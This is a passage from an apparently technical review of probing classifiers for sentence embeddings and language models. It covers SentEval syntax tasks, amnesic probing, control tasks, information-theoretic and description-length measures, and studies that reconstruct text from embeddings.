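| GloVe | 86.7 | 44.4 | 34.8 | 47.8 | 65.5 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa | 62.6 | 40.9 | 42.9 | 48.8 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
| Llama | 55.6 | 25.4 | 39.9 | 49.3 | 82.2 | 87.5 |

The composed embeddings reach almost the same scores on the two syntactic tasks whichever word vectors they start from, so most of the syntactic information probably comes from the tree. An ablation study supports this. Leaving out all three syntactic training tasks lowered the average score by less than one point, and not at all with Llama vectors.

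Tree-depth accuracy stays below 50%, which is surprising because the model receives a parse. In 2018, a max-pooling BiLSTM trained on English–German translation reached 52.3% without any parse, although with a somewhat different probe. Following the tree evidently doesn't make the network encode its depth in a form that a probe can easily recover.

The gains come with a large drop in word-content scores. The most important training task was writing out a node's own text, which makes the model a kind of autoencoder. Removing that task lowered scores by 9 to 10 points on average. These embeddings therefore resemble the autoencoders of 2018, which also scored low on word content.

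Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher treat word content as an outlier and leave it out of their averages. They argue that recent models do worse on it than simple baselines, and that its 1,000 classes make a probe with a hidden layer prone to overfitting. Leaving it out changes how their best version ranks. On the other seven tasks, that version averages 81.9%, against 78.4% for SBERT-WK, an older method that combines BERT's vectors without further training. With word content included, it averages 76.8%, below SBERT-WK (78.3%), InferSent (78.0%) and Skip-Thought (77.7%). Overfitting may explain some of the low scores, but every embedding in the comparison was tested with the same probe.

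They had also dropped bigram shift and semantic odd man out, because the disrupted sentences in those tasks can mislead the parser. The omission is reasonable, but it shows a limit of the design, since ordinary text contains errors and fragments too. It also removes a comparison in which transformers do well. BERT's marker token reaches 87.0% on bigram shift, where a plain average of fixed word vectors can do no better than chance.

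### A review of 147 probing studies

The three tasks are a small part of the research on syntax in transformers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles that appeared up to July 2025. Of the 147 studies among them that use probing, 85% report recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish failures, so the true rate is probably lower.

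In 56 of the studies, researchers identified the layers where their probes worked best, most often the middle ones. This agrees with BERT's top-constituents scores. Most of the studies describe the information as stronger in the middle layers but not confined to them, and different studies may call the same layers "middle" or "upper".

The evidence also covers a narrow range of models and languages. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Of the articles, 69% test only English. The finding about middle layers is therefore best established for small bidirectional models in English.

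The review compares probing with behavioural tests, in which a model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Models do better on agreement than on negation or hierarchical structure in these tests, but probes succeed at about the same rate on all three. If probes measured how well a model handles a construction, they should do worse on the difficult ones. Graichen and colleagues conclude that a successful probe does not reliably show how good a syntactic representation is or whether the model uses it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* supports this with a direct comparison, in which the accuracy of syntax probes did not explain how well the same models did on syntactic tests.

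## Properties that a model encodes without needing them

Syntax probes succeed even on constructions that language models handle badly, possibly because a vector can hold information that the model never uses. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe on vectors from a model that has already been trained. The probe's training doesn't depend on how the model uses those vectors, so a high score doesn't show that the property matters for the model's own task.

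In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether sentence encoders encode properties they don't need. They trained encoders on data in which a certain property could not help with the task, then probed the encoders for that property.

### Making a property useless

Ravichander and colleagues trained their encoders on language inference with data from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. For one dataset, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so that tense could not help to distinguish entailment from contradiction. They built similar datasets in which every subject or every object is singular.

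| Constant property | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 69,652 | 1,678 |
| Singular subject | 102,452 | 2,584 |
| Singular object | 43,178 | 1,060 |

These sets are much smaller than MultiNLI, and the difference in size could itself change what an encoder learns. The researchers therefore trained the same encoders, for comparison, on MultiNLI samples of the same size in which the property varies.

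One encoder added up the word vectors. The others were BiLSTMs that used their last state, or the average or maximum of their states. All started from pretrained GloVe vectors. The probe had one hidden layer of 200 units and used the SentEval tasks, in which the property varies. The table gives its accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50%.

| Encoder | Tense, varied | Tense, constant | Subject number, varied | Subject number, constant | Object number, varied | Object number, constant |
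|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| BiLSTM, max pooling | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

With average pooling, the probe predicted tense with 82.9% accuracy when tense varied in the encoder's training data and 82.8% when it didn't. The largest drop in accuracy in the table is 2.6 points.

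The encoders trained on constant data also did well on the inference task. On test pairs with the same constant property, they beat the comparison encoders in 11 of 12 cases, so the lack of variation did not hurt them. The property was not perfectly constant, because the rule that sorted sentences by tense agreed with the SentEval labels only 89% of the time. But a few stray present-tense sentences are unlikely to explain scores this close.

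An ordinary language-inference model, trained on varied data, may well use tense, and the experiment doesn't show otherwise. The probe gives nearly the same score whether or not a model uses tense, so the score can't show which models do.

### Where the information comes from

Pretrained word vectors are an obvious source of this information, since they already encode much about tense and number. Ravichander and colleagues retrained the encoders on all of MultiNLI, starting either from GloVe or from random word vectors that were updated only during the inference training. With average pooling, using random vectors instead of GloVe lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4% on tense, from 76.5% to 67.7% on subject number, and from 72.3% to 63.9% on object number.

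Probing an encoder that starts from pretrained word vectors therefore tests both the task that trained the encoder and the task that produced the vectors. The comparison is imperfect, because the encoders with random vectors were also worse at language inference (about 63% against 70%).

Even without pretrained vectors, the probes stayed above chance, and their accuracy again depended little on whether the property had been useful in training. With average pooling, the tense probe scored 63.8% when tense varied in the training data and 63.1% when it was constant.

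The researchers then built an artificial task to see whether an encoder would also store noise. The sentences were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, up to 30 letters long. One string "entailed" another if both began with the same letter, so "a" entailed "ab" but not "ba". They then inserted the letter *c* at a random position after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings. A BiLSTM with 200 units solved the task perfectly, and a classifier could tell with 90.3% accuracy from its last state whether a string contained a *c*, against about 50% for guessing.

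A likely explanation is that a recurrent network updates its state with every letter it reads, and this training doesn't reward it for erasing information it doesn't need. When Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the state from 10 to 600 units, accuracy on the main task hardly changed, but the probe found the *c* less often in the smaller networks. An embedding with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for information that its training never required.

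### What carries over to the three tasks

Ravichander and colleagues probed only for tense, subject number and object number, and left transformers to future work. They argue that a high probing score doesn't show that the encoder's training task required the property, and this reasoning applies to any probe, including those for word content, tree depth and top constituents.

The problem with pretrained word vectors also applies here. Conneau and colleagues started all their encoders from fastText vectors, and training on language inference did not improve their max-pooling BiLSTM's scores on any of the three tasks.

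The size of the effect may not carry over to tree depth. A single verb or noun usually determines tense or number, but tree depth depends on the structure of the whole sentence, so pretrained word vectors can provide less information about it. Someone could rerun the experiment for top constituents by keeping only MultiNLI pairs in which "NP VP ." is the sequence for both sentences. Word content is harder to make irrelevant to the task, since language inference depends on the words.

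Transformers such as BERT learn by predicting words. Almost any property of a sentence might help a little with that, so it is hard to find one that is certainly useless to them.

A probe can also succeed when the property is missing from the vector. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), probes scored above 50% on vectors that lacked the feature defining the property but contained a correlated one, and their accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation. Tree depth is especially prone to this problem because many word cues correlate with it.

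### What probes remain good for

Ravichander and colleagues object to using probes to find out which information a model relies on for its task, but they see a use for probes when an embedding is later used for a different purpose. Someone training a topic classifier on finished embeddings cares whether the words can be read from the vector, but not whether the encoder needed them.

They also write that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. A model may not use a property that a probe can read from its embeddings, but it can't use information that isn't there. Similarly, if researchers suppress a property during training and the model still does its task equally well, it doesn't need that property. If the model does worse, the reason is less clear, because the suppression may have removed something else or made the task harder to learn.

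Negative results still depend on the probe, as Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the 2018 autoencoders had low word-content scores even though their decoders had learned to reproduce sentences from the same vectors.

### Comparing probes with grammatical judgements

If syntax probes measured a model's grammatical knowledge, models with higher probe scores should prefer grammatical sentences more reliably. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5 and Llama 3.

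They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. In one pair, "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" is correct and "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina" is not. A model succeeds on a pair if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

For each model, the researchers trained three kinds of probe on parsed newspaper text to recover dependency trees: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant of it, and a probe that predicts each word's head. They chose the best layer for each probe and applied it to the grammatical BLiMP sentences. They then used linear regression to predict a model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score.

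| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Variant of the structural probe | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

The probe score explained at most about 5% of the difference between models (adjusted R²), and none of the slopes was statistically significant.

The researchers also looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately. Only one showed a significant relationship: agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its antecedent, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". As a control, they trained a probe unrelated to syntax, which estimated the distance between two words' GloVe vectors. This control significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so a single correlation of this kind is weak evidence that the models use syntactic representations.

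A sentence pair tests only one link in the tree, while the probe score covers all of them. The researchers therefore selected four difficult sets of pairs and checked only the link that matters, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's success in finding the link agreed with the model's choice in only 40–60% of cases. Two coin flips would agree 50% of the time.

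The regressions have only 32 data points, so they can't rule out a modest relationship. The behavioural measure is also imperfect, since the probability of a sentence also reflects how common its words are and how plausible its content is.

#### Probing for grammaticality itself

Two studies from 2026 trained probes to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences instead of recovering trees. Both used the last token's vector, a kind of sentence embedding.

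In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. A linear probe trained to detect the damage did better than sentence probability on three English grammar benchmarks, including BLiMP. It did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests it had learned something closer to grammar than to general likelihood. The English probe also worked in other languages, though sentence probability did better on matched Dutch pairs.

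Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe in 25 models. They subtracted the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from the average vector of grammatical ones and classified new sentences by their position along the resulting direction. On BLiMP pairs, the probe did up to 13 points worse than sentence probability in small models and up to 7 points better in large ones.

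Li and Kim also trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that relying on probability would mislead the probes. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points. So a probe for the property that BLiMP tests can match the models' behaviour fairly well, but a probe for the whole dependency tree gives little information about it. Neither study shows that the models use the direction the probe found.

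### Removing a property and watching the behaviour

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by intervening on its vectors. Such experiments are still uncommon. Graichen and colleagues found interventions in only 19% of the studies they reviewed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers can then test with interventions.

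*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that starts from an ordinary probe. The method assumes that if a model uses a property, removing the property should make the model worse at its task.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the model's vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifier used.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeat until the best classifier does no better than the majority score.
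4. Feed the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure how well it does its original task.

For a single direction *w* of length 1, the second step replaces a vector *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*. If *h* is (3, 1) and *w* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). A classifier that uses only the component along *w* now gets zero for every word.

Any change to the vectors might worsen the model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second check, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer to see whether the lost information explained the drop in performance.

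They applied this to the final layer of BERT, with the model predicting each word of a sentence it could see in full. With nothing removed, it got 94% of the words right. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority score | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
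| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information seriously damaged BERT's predictions. In a version of the experiment that hid the word BERT had to predict, the model replaced function words with content words, for instance "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

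Phrase boundaries are the closest of these properties to top constituents. A probe could read them well, but removing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information before its final layer. When they removed it from earlier layers, with the target word hidden, the losses were largest at layers 5 and 7 for the start of a phrase and at layer 6 for the end, though those for the start were small. BERT's top-constituents scores also peak around these layers.

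Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt the model's performance. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the results for phrase boundaries are enough to show that a model does not necessarily use a property just because a probe scores high on it.

#### How much damage comes from the removal itself

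To remove dependency relations, Elazar and colleagues took 738 directions out of 768-dimensional vectors. Removing that many random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the experiments and compared the original method with two gentler ones. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the one from the average of the other classes' vectors to the average of that class's vectors. LEACE removes all the information that a linear classifier could use to predict the property, while changing the vectors less. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the effect of removing random directions in brackets.

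| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the rerun, removing two of the three properties with the original method did less damage than removing random directions, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses them. With the gentler methods, removing a property always did more damage than removing random directions. BERT does seem to use dependency relations at this layer, but removing them lowers its performance by 7 to 15 points rather than eliminating almost all of it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the phrase-boundary tests because they didn't have the data.

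The more completely an intervention removes a property, the more it tends to damage others. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) treats this as a trade-off and scores interventions on both how completely they remove the property and how well they preserve the others. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) removed SentEval properties one at a time and probed for the others. Removal usually left the other properties readable, but tree depth and top constituents were exceptions. If a model did worse after losing either of them, the cause might therefore be the loss of a related property.

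#### Nesting depth in bracket sequences

In artificial languages, researchers know exactly which structure a model needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as "([{}])". The depth at each position is the number of brackets still open, which in this example runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket still open.

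Probes could read the depth from the models' vectors, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that encode depth did not lower accuracy on those versions. But when the researchers blocked the models' attention to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked attention to a random position.

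This is the closest parallel to the tree-depth task, although it measures the depth at each position instead of the greatest depth in a sentence. The models were also tiny, and each closing bracket depends on a single earlier bracket, whereas understanding a sentence often requires combining several pieces of information. Sharma and colleagues also found that the directions for depth and distance help to compute where the model attends, so this information may contribute to the computation even though removing it from the vectors afterwards has little effect.

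## How the choice of probe changes the result

A probing score depends on the classifier as well as the embedding. For instance, adding a hidden layer to the classifier raised the tree-depth score even for the bag of vectors. A large enough classifier may learn a task mostly from its own training examples.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their probe predicted a single word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from its ELMo vector. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "cat" might always be labelled a preposition. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, the probe can learn them only by identifying each word from its vector and memorising its tag.

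Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives the results in percent.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 0.1-point lead over the linear probe is not evidence of information that only a nonlinear probe can extract. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights could also raise selectivity, but dropout mostly did not. Conneau and colleagues chose their probe settings by validation accuracy, which doesn't penalise memorising.

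On a harder task, finding each word's head in the dependency tree, an MLP scored 92.3% and a simpler probe without a hidden layer scored 89.0%. The control version randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The MLP scored 93.0% on this control, higher than on real syntax. Hewitt and Liang still think a carefully restricted MLP can be useful for trees, because the simpler probe seems unable to extract some of the information.

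Selectivity can also change a comparison between embeddings. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy comes from word identities, which are easier to read from that layer.

The same result exposes a weakness of the measure. If one probe memorises better from one layer than from another, control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after contradictory results for a method that gets the labels by prompting the language model instead of training a classifier on its vectors. The method scored 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite.

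### Random labels for whole sentences

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline and describes them as assigning random labels to inputs. This doesn't work for sentence embeddings if each sentence gets its own random label. A word like "cat" can appear in both the training and test sets, but a whole sentence almost never does, and no probe can predict the random label of a new sentence. Control accuracy on the top-constituent task will therefore always be about 5%, and selectivity adds no information beyond the majority score.

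A sentence-level control needs a feature that recurs across sentences and could serve as a shortcut. The controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could be adapted. The paper's probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the correct answer. Success depends partly on the state's position in the reasoning, so one control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position.

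For tree depth, the obvious shortcut is sentence length. A control could assign a random depth to each length so that, for example, every 14-word sentence counts as depth 9 and every 15-word sentence as depth 6. The probe would have to read the length and memorise 24 arbitrary depths, one for each length from 5 to 28 words. Shuffling the real depths among sentences of equal length would show how much a probe can score from length alone. For top constituents, the control could assign a random class to each opening word.

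Word content has no useful control of this kind. Its labels are already word identities, so randomly renaming the 1,000 classes doesn't change the task, and selectivity would be zero for any probe.

### What an embedding contains and what a probe can read

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the number of bits that a representation *R* provides about a label *T*:

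I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*).

H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label *T*, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation *R* is known. The top-constituent task has 20 equally common classes, so its H(*T*) is log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits.

The argument rests on the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information. An encoder computes the embedding *R* from the sentence *S*, so

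I(*T*; *R*) ≤ I(*T*; *S*).

Now suppose that some function recovers the sentence from its embedding. Then *S* is also the result of processing *R*, and the inequality holds in the other direction too:

I(*T*; *S*) ≤ I(*T*; *R*).

Pimentel and colleagues proved that the sequence of word vectors BERT produces contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, assuming that no two words in context receive the same vector. The same reasoning applies to a single sentence embedding if no two sentences share one. An average of fixed word vectors doesn't meet this condition, because sentences with the same words in a different order get the same average.

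In SentEval's top-constituents task, a parser computed the labels from the sentences, so each sentence completely determines its label. Any encoder that gives every sentence its own vector therefore preserves all 4.32 bits of information about the label. If the 2018 encoders do this, the untrained convolutional network that scored 47.5% contained as much information about top constituents as the parse-tree encoder that scored 89.6%. The scores would then differ because the label was easier to read from the parse-tree encoder's vectors.

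A probe *q* supplies a lower bound on the information. Its cross-entropy H*_q*(*T* | *R*), the average number of bits by which it misses the correct label, is never smaller than H(*T* | *R*), so

H(*T*) − H*_q*(*T* | *R*) ≤ I(*T*; *R*).

A better probe gives a closer bound, so Pimentel and colleagues advise using the best probe available, however complex. They see no difference in principle between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. They also criticise control tasks for removing the ambiguity of natural language, since in these tasks "love" would always be a noun or always be a verb. A lookup table is the ideal solution to such a task, and they ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising when people must memorise words to learn a language.

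In place of control tasks, they propose a control function *c*, which strips something from the representation. The gain is the information lost by stripping it:

*G* = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; *c*(*R*)).

In their experiments, *c* replaced each of BERT's vectors with a fixed fastText vector for the same word, so the gain measured the benefit of context. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. The gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61 in English and −0.13 bits in Turkish. In theory the gain cannot be negative, because discarding context cannot add information, but the estimate can be because the probes learn from limited data. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the error in the estimate is the difference between how far each probe falls short of the ideal, so it cancels only if both probes fit equally well.

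So even an experiment designed to measure how much information exists partly measured how easily a probe could learn to extract it. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is reasonable to study and recommend defining it rigorously, but they do not attempt a definition.

### Rebuilding the sentence from its embedding

The equality holds only if the sentence can be recovered from its embedding. The embedding is large enough to store the sentence, since a vector of 768 32-bit numbers has 24,576 bits and 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 need at most about 312.

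In *Vec2Sent*, Kerscher and Eger (2020) trained a recurrent network to reconstruct a sentence from its embedding. They trained on 1.4 million news sentences of up to 15 tokens and tested nine encoders on 10,000 more. They counted how often the output matched the original exactly, and how often it had the same words in any order.

Averaged word vectors did best at keeping the words but often lost their order. One test sentence quotes Stoller as saying that the point is, he's not sure. From the average, the decoder produced a sentence in which he is sure. From Sentence-BERT's vector, it produced a sentence about not knowing the answer to a question, which is closer in meaning but shares few words with the original. InferSent had the most exact matches, while Sentence-BERT ranked seventh of nine on exact matches but first on applications.

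The ranking of encoders barely depended on the decoder. When Kerscher and Eger used a simpler network or one-seventh of the training data, the rank correlations with the original results stayed at 0.80 or above. Exact reconstruction also predicted performance in applications better than word content did, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.23. Tree depth and top constituents were among the few SentEval tasks whose weakest correlation with any application was higher than that of the reconstruction measures. Conneau and colleagues had instead found word content to be the best predictor. The newer study tested only nine encoders, so the choice of encoders may explain the difference.

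Later decoders recover much more. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues released vec2text, which guesses the text, then repeatedly revises the guess by comparing its embedding with the target embedding. In its best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token inputs exactly. *ctELM* (2026), a study of clinical trial embeddings, notes that a 2025 reproduction confirmed vec2text's main findings.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to two commercial embedding models and an older open one, GTR-base. They trained on about 8.8 million web passages and tested on 800 texts per category, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

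| Text | GTR-base | Mistral embedding | OpenAI embedding (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

These rates are lower than the 92% from 2023, but the texts and search settings differ. They are also minimum estimates, because a longer search or a better decoder might recover more. Some of the recovered text may come from the decoder, which can supply common phrases without the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that repetitive wording such as "What are the symptoms of..." may have helped with the health texts, but they did not test this by running the decoder without an embedding. Even if the decoder can easily produce the template, it could seldom guess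 the particular disease, so a good part of each exact match must come from the embedding.

Other work addresses whether a language model's input can be recovered from its representations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different inputs lead to different representations. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) holds that models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because some of their operations map different inputs to the same output, but that they are invertible on the inputs they actually receive. Neither claim settles the question for sentence embeddings in general, because pooling can still give different sentences the same embedding.

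Where a decoder rebuilds the exact sentence, a parser can compute its tree depth, however low a probe's score.

### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a way to measure how easily labels can be extracted from embeddings. In their setup, Alice has a set of embeddings with their labels, Bob has only the embeddings, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe shortens the message by predicting the labels. If it gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0 bits when *p* is 1 and 1 bit when *p* is 0.5.

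Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the cost must also cover the probe. The online code does this indirectly. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With *K* classes and blocks ending at *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p* (each later label, from the probe trained on all earlier blocks).

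Suppose 800 sentences are divided equally among four classes. Without a probe, encoding each label takes 2 bits, or 1,600 bits in total. The invented figures below compare two encoders.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits per label, encoder A | Total, A | Bits per label, encoder B | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
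| 201–400 | first 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 300 |
| 401–800 | first 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.25 | 100 |
| All | | | 500 | | 800 |

With 400 training examples, the probes for encoders A and B do equally well, so an ordinary probing experiment would rate the encoders the same. But the description length is 500 bits for A and 800 for B, because the probe needs more examples to find the pattern in B's embeddings.

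Voita and Titov also used a variational code, whose length includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights at the required precision. A simple rule needs few precise weights, so it takes few bits to send. The two codes gave similar results.

Voita and Titov tested description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, an MLP scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task, so accuracy suggested that the random tags were better encoded. Description length, measured with an online code, gave the opposite result, since the parts of speech took 173 kilobits and the random tags took 302. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order on this layer in eight cases, while description length never did.

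The measure also separated trained encoders from untrained ones more clearly. In a task where the probe labelled phrases by type, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, it scored 86.4% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 77.6% when random weights replaced everything above the word vectors. The online codes were 570 and 1,081 kilobits respectively.

Description length still depends on the type of probe and on the order and size of the data blocks. Voita and Titov applied it to words and phrases rather than sentence embeddings, but it could be calculated for any SentEval task by retraining the usual probe on growing subsets of the training data. It would not show whether the encoder needs the probed property.

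### Classifier, training size and class balance

If probing scores reflect how easily a classifier can extract information, changing the classifier or the amount of training data could change which encoder scores best. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested this in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* with seven encoders, from averaged word vectors to BERT, on nine tasks that included word content, tree depth and top constituents. They combined four classifiers with six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences.

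For logistic regression, the MLP and random forests (which combine many decision trees), the rankings of encoders at two training sizes had an average rank correlation of about 0.8 and a minimum of about 0.5. Naive Bayes was much less consistent, with an average of 0.63 and a minimum of 0.17. Rankings at SentEval's standard training size of 100,000 agreed less well with those at other sizes than rankings at 10,000 or 20,000 did.

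Logistic regression and the MLP agreed most closely, with an average correlation of 0.79 between their scores across training sizes. Random forests agreed less well with them, at about 0.63, and Naive Bayes hardly at all, at about 0.2. The most stable combination was logistic regression with 10,000 sentences. Eger and colleagues caution that a stable result may still be wrong, since most settings could share the same bias.

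They set every correlation with a p-value above 0.2 to zero. With seven encoders, that removes any correlation below roughly 0.55, so the averages may understate how consistent the rankings are.

An appendix to *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* reports how class balance affected results on four two-way tasks. Eger and colleagues made one class five or ten times as common as the other in the training data and correlated the results with those for balanced data. The correlation was usually between 0.6 and 0.8 for bigram shift and subject–verb agreement, but typically zero for subject number and for telling active from passive sentences.

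That test included none of the three main tasks, but it matters for tree depth, whose classes are uneven. Eger and colleagues report that its largest class is 2.2 times the size of its smallest. Changing the sampling could therefore alter both the majority score and the ranking of encoders on tree depth.

#### From English to other languages

Eger and colleagues then used the stable setting to probe encoders in Turkish, Russian and Georgian. The encoders' scores in English mostly had zero or weakly positive correlations with their scores in these three languages, which correlated better with one another. Bigram shift was the only task whose scores correlated positively across every pair of languages. Of the three main tasks, the researchers included only word content, which they reduced to 30 words to suit the smaller datasets. Tree depth and top constituents need a good parser, and the researchers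 had none for Georgian.

Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska had found that results for English and Polish mostly agreed. Eger and colleagues consider their result more plausible because, they argue, a good encoder should store what matters in its language. But their comparison changes more than the language. They trained InferSent on machine-translated text for the other languages, the probing sentences came from different sources, and the classes were less balanced. In the Georgian word-content task, the largest class was four times the size of the smallest.

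Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-PROBE*, show that the source of the text matters even within English. They rebuilt most of the SentEval tasks from Wikipedia in English, French, German, Spanish and Russian. Their six encoders scored similarly on the English Wikipedia sentences and the original book sentences, with visible differences on word content and tree depth. However, they had also switched the tree-depth task from constituency to dependency trees. They left out the top-constituent task because Wikipedia's sentences varied too little in structure.

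### Test items that a probe can memorise

The test data can also hide differences between encoders. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets in which a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of them. Many test items also appeared in the training data, always with the same label. If "Google" is always labelled an organisation in the training data, a probe can memorise the answer and ignore the context.

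They removed these items from the test sets and compared pretrained BERT with a copy with random weights. The table gives some of the results for an MLP probe, in percent. The scores on the full test sets are calculated from the relative drops they report.

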